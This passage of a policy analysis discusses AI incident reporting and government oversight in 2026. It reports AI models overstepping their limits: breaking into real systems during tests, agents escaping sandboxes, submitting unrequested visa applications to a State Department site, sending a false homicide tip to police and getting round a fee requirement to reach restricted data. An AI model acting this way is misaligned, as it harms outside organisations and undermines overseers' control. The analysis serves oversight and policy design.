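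Companies hand research work over to AI gradually, so regular reports, perhaps quarterly, would suit this subject better than a single notice. The reports would also have to be confidential, because a competitor that learned which tasks a company had automated, and how much computing power it gave them, could copy the approach. That would hurt the company more than the news that a capability exists. The government could still publish a rough estimate of how much AI was speeding up research across the industry.

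### How the government heard about the visa applications

Neither proposal was in force in 2026, and the US government learned about some of the companies' internal work only because models had acted on outside systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had broken into real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. They included Mythos 5 and an internal research model, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Mills reports that unreleased models also attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandboxes to carry out the attack.

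The visa case was stranger and much less harmful. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that Anthropic had given a model a practice copy of a US government form to fill in. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It sent one visa application in May and 19 in August, all incomplete. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the applications in late September and told the department on 8 October.

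Anthropic published its own account the next day. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) also describes models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and got around a token or fee requirement to reach restricted data. Another model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed this too in late September, and the police learned of it in early October.

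Some of the exact dates are not public, so the delays can only be given as ranges. In the figures below, "late September" means 21 to 30 September and "early October" means 1 to 9 October.

| Event | Event to discovery | Discovery to report | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visa application in May | 113–152 days | 8–17 days | 130–160 days |
| Visa applications in August | 21–60 days | 8–17 days | 38–68 days |
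| Police tip in July | 52–91 days | 1–18 days | 62–100 days |

Most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the incidents. A 72-hour reporting deadline starting at discovery would still have left the State Department unaware of the May application for at least 116 days. A rule could shorten that wait by requiring companies to review what their models do on outside websites within a fixed time, such as a week. Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). These restrictions should prevent some incidents but will not help anyone notice the ones that still happen.

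Other companies waited longer to disclose incidents they knew about. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health scheme, and then sent the notice to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings before it finished investigating. A short first notice followed by a full report would avoid such delays.

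### The October demand for reports

The visa applications prompted the first public demand from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had formed at the end of September. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force's leaders wrote in a statement on 9 October that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They added that the "notification and remediation process is not optional." Curi and colleagues reproduce the statement in full.

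The statement's legal force is doubtful. It cited no statute, named no penalty, and did not define an incident or specify how soon "immediately" was. The only agreement it mentioned was a memorandum of understanding with the leading developers, apparently the voluntary accord of 29 September. A company that had not signed the accord would have even less reason to think itself bound by the statement.

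Other laws do little to fill the gap. Fischer and Presta conclude that no federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, and that none so far has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident in the state laws. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, a standard that is hard to apply when no person chose the target. The EU's duty to report serious incidents arguably does not cover the attack on Hugging Face, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious damage to property. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines do include cybersecurity breaches.

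The demand may still have influenced companies. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers, which had seen in June how quickly officials could take a model off the market. But without a definition, a company that wants to cooperate has to guess what to report, and a reluctant one can leave out what it doesn't want to disclose.

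The task force also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public, while Anthropic withheld the names of affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Anthropic was right about the timing, because an affected organisation needs to know immediately, but the public can wait for the details until the organisation has fixed the weakness.

At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a Pentagon undersecretary, is to build a reporting system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

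A day later, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance with a usable definition of a "control incident". Hoefer explains that one occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker directed the agent.

The visa applications fit this definition well. The episode in which an early version of Mythos Preview posted its escape method online without being asked probably fits too, though California's law did not clearly cover it. Under the guidance, companies should also keep logs that are hard to alter, reconstruct what the agent did and fix the controls before restarting the system. The guidance would be a good basis for a legal duty, but for now companies can ignore it.

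### The November offer on liability

Hoefer points out that a candid incident report can show what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Investigators need those facts to prevent the next incident, but someone suing or prosecuting the company could use them too. In October the administration was embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*), which gave companies more reason to worry that their reports would be used against them.

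On 12 November the task force changed direction. Its officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, according to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026). They argued that existing standards for acting on cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information.

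The aim is reasonable, but the offer is weak. The account comes from an unnamed official describing a private meeting, and a company's lawyers would want a public text before relying on the offer. Advice to federal agencies also does not stop a state attorney general or an injured person from suing. Twelve months is short, because an investigation could easily begin after the relief expires. A safe harbour written into law, like the one O'Brien and colleagues proposed for capability reports, would be much more dependable.

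The protection should also depend on how quickly a company reports. If a company keeps its protection however long it waits, it has little reason to report in three days instead of thirty. Agencies could protect a company that sends a first notice within 72 hours of discovering an incident and completes it later. They could withdraw protection from a company that conceals an incident until a journalist asks about it.

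### Incident reports and capability reports

An incident report, which describes something a model has done, is usually firmer evidence than a capability report, which describes what a model could do. The incident took place outside the test's intended limits, it often left logs, and the affected organisation may be able to confirm it, as the State Department did with the 20 applications. Outsiders can also investigate. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks, to independently investigate Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity incidents.

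Incidents can also expose faults in a model's judgment, which capability tests are not designed to find. In those cybersecurity cases, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and would take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. A company could measure its model's hacking ability precisely and still not know that the model would attack a real target by mistake.

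Incident reports are also worth collecting because tests can miss rare behaviour. If a model completes 10,000 independent test tasks without crossing a boundary, its true rate of doing so could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, a company running a million similar tasks a month would have about 300 incidents. Larger tests could lower the upper limit, but only records of everyday use would show how often incidents occurred.

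Incident reports come too late to prevent the first incident. The government could learn from the visa applications with almost no harm done, but with a biological weapon, the first incident might be the outbreak. A lack of incidents is also weak evidence that a model is safe, since a model that can design a dangerous virus may never have had a user who asked for one. And an incident doesn't always point to a new capability. The false police tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had released in 2025, and any chatbot with internet access could have written it.

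Near-miss reports can provide some of the missing time. The October guidance defines a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and sets up channels for reporting it to the three agencies. If an agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it, the company has a real event to study before anyone is hurt. Near-miss reporting works well for models that act on their own but poorly for misuse, because an unreleased model has few malicious users whose failed attempts could serve as a warning. If a model could help someone make a pathogen, defenders still need a capability report to prepare before its release.
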